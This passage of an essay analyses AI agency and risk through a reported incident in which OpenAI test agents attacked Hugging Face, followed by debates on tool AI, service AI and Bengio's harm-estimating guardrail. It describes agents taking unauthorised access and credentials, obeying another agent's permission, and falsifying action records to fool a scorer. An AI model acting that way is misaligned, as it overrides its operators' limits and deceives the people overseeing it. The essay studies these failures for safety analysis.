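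A few agents refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong. Another recognised that an action was unauthorised and held back, but went ahead after a different agent, which had no more authority than it did, posted permission and a six-minute deadline.

This is much closer to what people fear from agents than anything MCAS did. OpenAI had not listed the methods the agents used, and would have forbidden them. When one approach failed, the agents tried another. Some experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions, although in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person.

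There is less evidence that the agents resisted being stopped. Much of the attack ended when many of them stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators don't know. After Hugging Face shut out the rest, one agent considered replacing an expired credential, but others reported the loss of access or waited for it to return.

The danger also depended partly on the instructions, software and monitoring around the model. OpenAI ran the test without the protections that its customers' systems have. In later trials, it found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also says that its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, which was switched off for these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack reached Hugging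 Face.

### Did the agents decide, and why?

The agents' behaviour fits the strong sense of "decide" much better than MCAS's does. Their written reasoning includes possible actions and their possible consequences. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, raised an ethical concern and invited the others to veto the idea, which one of them did. However, nobody has published a test that alters these plans, as Bush and colleagues altered the Sokoban network's, so the written reasons may not be what determined the agents' actions.

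Some evidence also suggests that the agents responded to what their actions would achieve, as Kenton and colleagues' causal test requires. One agent that coordinated much of the work pursued the possibility that Hugging Face's computers were linked to the test. After other agents looked for a link and found none, it seemed to pursue the attack less. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

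The agents still made a decision even though they were wrong about the scorer. The predictive fuel controller compares nine options even when its model of the injectors is backwards. In the same way, the agents compared plans using a false belief about the scorer, and that belief kept them working on a problem that didn't exist.

In the institutional sense, people at OpenAI decided to run the test with fewer safeguards, but nobody decided to attack Hugging Face. The company still has something to answer for. It has acknowledged that one of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May, and that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

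Accounts of the agents' motives differ somewhat. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a main cause of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues think understanding the scorer mattered more. Both explanations could be right, either for different agents or for the same agent on different days.

It's even less clear why so many agents joined in. They may have wanted to pass their own tests, but that doesn't explain why some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents were generally inclined to help other agents. One researcher suggested that training in teamwork could have led agents to treat each other's messages as instructions, but the investigators weren't asked to examine this. An agent that obeys any message resembling an order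 needs a different remedy from one that will do anything for a high score.

The investigators couldn't settle this by experiment because they had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that Sol tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Investigators also took some time to understand MCAS, but MCAS had no role in producing their report.

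OpenAI also set the dates the researchers could cover, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from what they published. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to these terms and called for the access and independence that American air-crash investigators have. METR wants outside researchers to study the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

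### Building tools instead

If agency adds to the danger, developers could try to build powerful AI without it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would also act on what it had worked out. Karnofsky thought even a very intelligent system could work like Google Maps, showing people its recommendation, the likely results and the alternatives, and leaving them to choose.

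Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that a route is unusually easy to check. If a system recommends a plan with thousands of steps for curing a disease, it has to choose which consequences to mention, and people may not notice what it leaves out. The officers who approve target lists already have a version of this problem, although their software is much simpler.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose out to agents, partly because people are slow. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve each step of a task, 1,000 steps require more than eight hours of approvals. A competitor that lets its system act without approval will finish first.

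Branwen's other reason is that acting makes a system more capable. An agent can choose what to measure, which experiment to run and how to use its computing time. The technician who unplugged the Elantra's vacuum hose learned something that the stored fault codes couldn't show. A tool can recommend the same test, but someone else has to do it and report back. Companies have since worked hard to develop agents, much as Branwen expected. But commercial pressure doesn't make an outcome inevitable, since governments restrict many profitable products.

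In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a part or testing somebody else's design. Together they could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, including developing new services, but none would need long-term goals of its own. People already do complicated work this way, by dividing it among specialists.

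One objection is that several services might together amount to an agent. If one sets sub-goals, another plans, a third acts and a fourth checks the results, the whole loop may pursue a goal that none of its parts represents. The Hugging Face incident is a problem for Drexler's picture because OpenAI had given each agent a separate, limited task, and they formed a group anyway. He could answer that those agents were nothing like his services, since many ran for days with large budgets and a strong drive to get a passing score. That seems fair, but it means that besides dividing the work, somebody must keep the parts from combining in ways nobody planned.

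Yoshua Bengio and colleagues went further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would keep several theories in play and weigh each by how well the evidence supported it. One use would be as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if it was too high:

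$$P(\text{harm}\mid a, D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid a, T)$$

Here *a* is the proposed action, *D* is the data and *T* is a theory. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and gives the action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while the only other theory has a probability of 0.1 and gives it a 20% chance. The weighted average chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would therefore block the action, although a system that used only the more probable theory would allow it.

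The most obvious objection is that anyone can turn such a predictor into an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action and repeat the process. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger, and avoiding it would require controls on who can use the system and how. Predictions can also change what they predict, so an accurate system could cause harm without having any goals. If it publicly predicts that a bank will probably fail, for example, customers may withdraw their money and make the bank fail.

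Branwen's argument applies here too, since companies may prefer agents that can do the work. The guardrail partly answers this because it would work alongside agents and wouldn't have to replace them. But it would have to recognise harm in unfamiliar situations, and it would sometimes block harmless actions. If it wrongly blocked one in every 1,000 actions, it would interrupt a 10,000-action task about ten times. The people running the agents would then be tempted to raise the limit.

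### Properties that come apart

The word "agent" covers several properties that affect risk, and a system can have some without the others. Risk depends on how many different things a system can do, how well it can predict their results and how long it keeps trying. It also depends on what the system may do without approval, how fast it acts and how easily someone can stop it.

| System | Range of actions | Prediction | Persistence | Authority | Speed | Stopping it |
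|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel loop | one adjustment | none | while the engine runs | fuel, within a limit | many times a minute | turn off the engine |
| Landmine | one explosion | none | often years | can kill without approval | instant | somebody has to find it |
| Original MCAS | one movement, repeated | none | activated again after each correction | could overpower the pilots | seconds | two switches, if used in time |
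| Navigation app | displays routes | good, within its map | until arrival | none | seconds | ignore it |
| OpenAI's test agents | very wide | good in places, wrong about the scorer | up to several days | little granted, much taken | many agents at once | took days |

The landmine has almost none of the abilities of an agent, but its persistence and authority make it deadly. MCAS was dangerous because it combined authority with persistence, and the FAA made Boeing reduce both. The navigation app compares options as a planner does, so a regulator who asked only whether each system was an agent would have worried most about the app, even though it can't act on any of those options.

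How much each of these properties matters also depends on the others. Speed matters little in a system that can do no damage, and great authority matters less if a person can cancel an action before it takes effect. Good prediction can make a system safer, as it might have on the 737 MAX, or help it get around a safeguard.

In the last row, OpenAI's agents gained internet access, credentials and the help of other agents, none of which OpenAI had meant them to have. An assessment of their permissions at the start of the test would have been out of date within days. In the other rows, designers and users set the system's limits, even where they set them badly. A mine can't give itself a second explosive charge, and MCAS couldn't acquire control of the engines. If a system can plan well enough to extend its own permissions, an assessor also has to ask what it could obtain and what goal would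 give it a reason to try.
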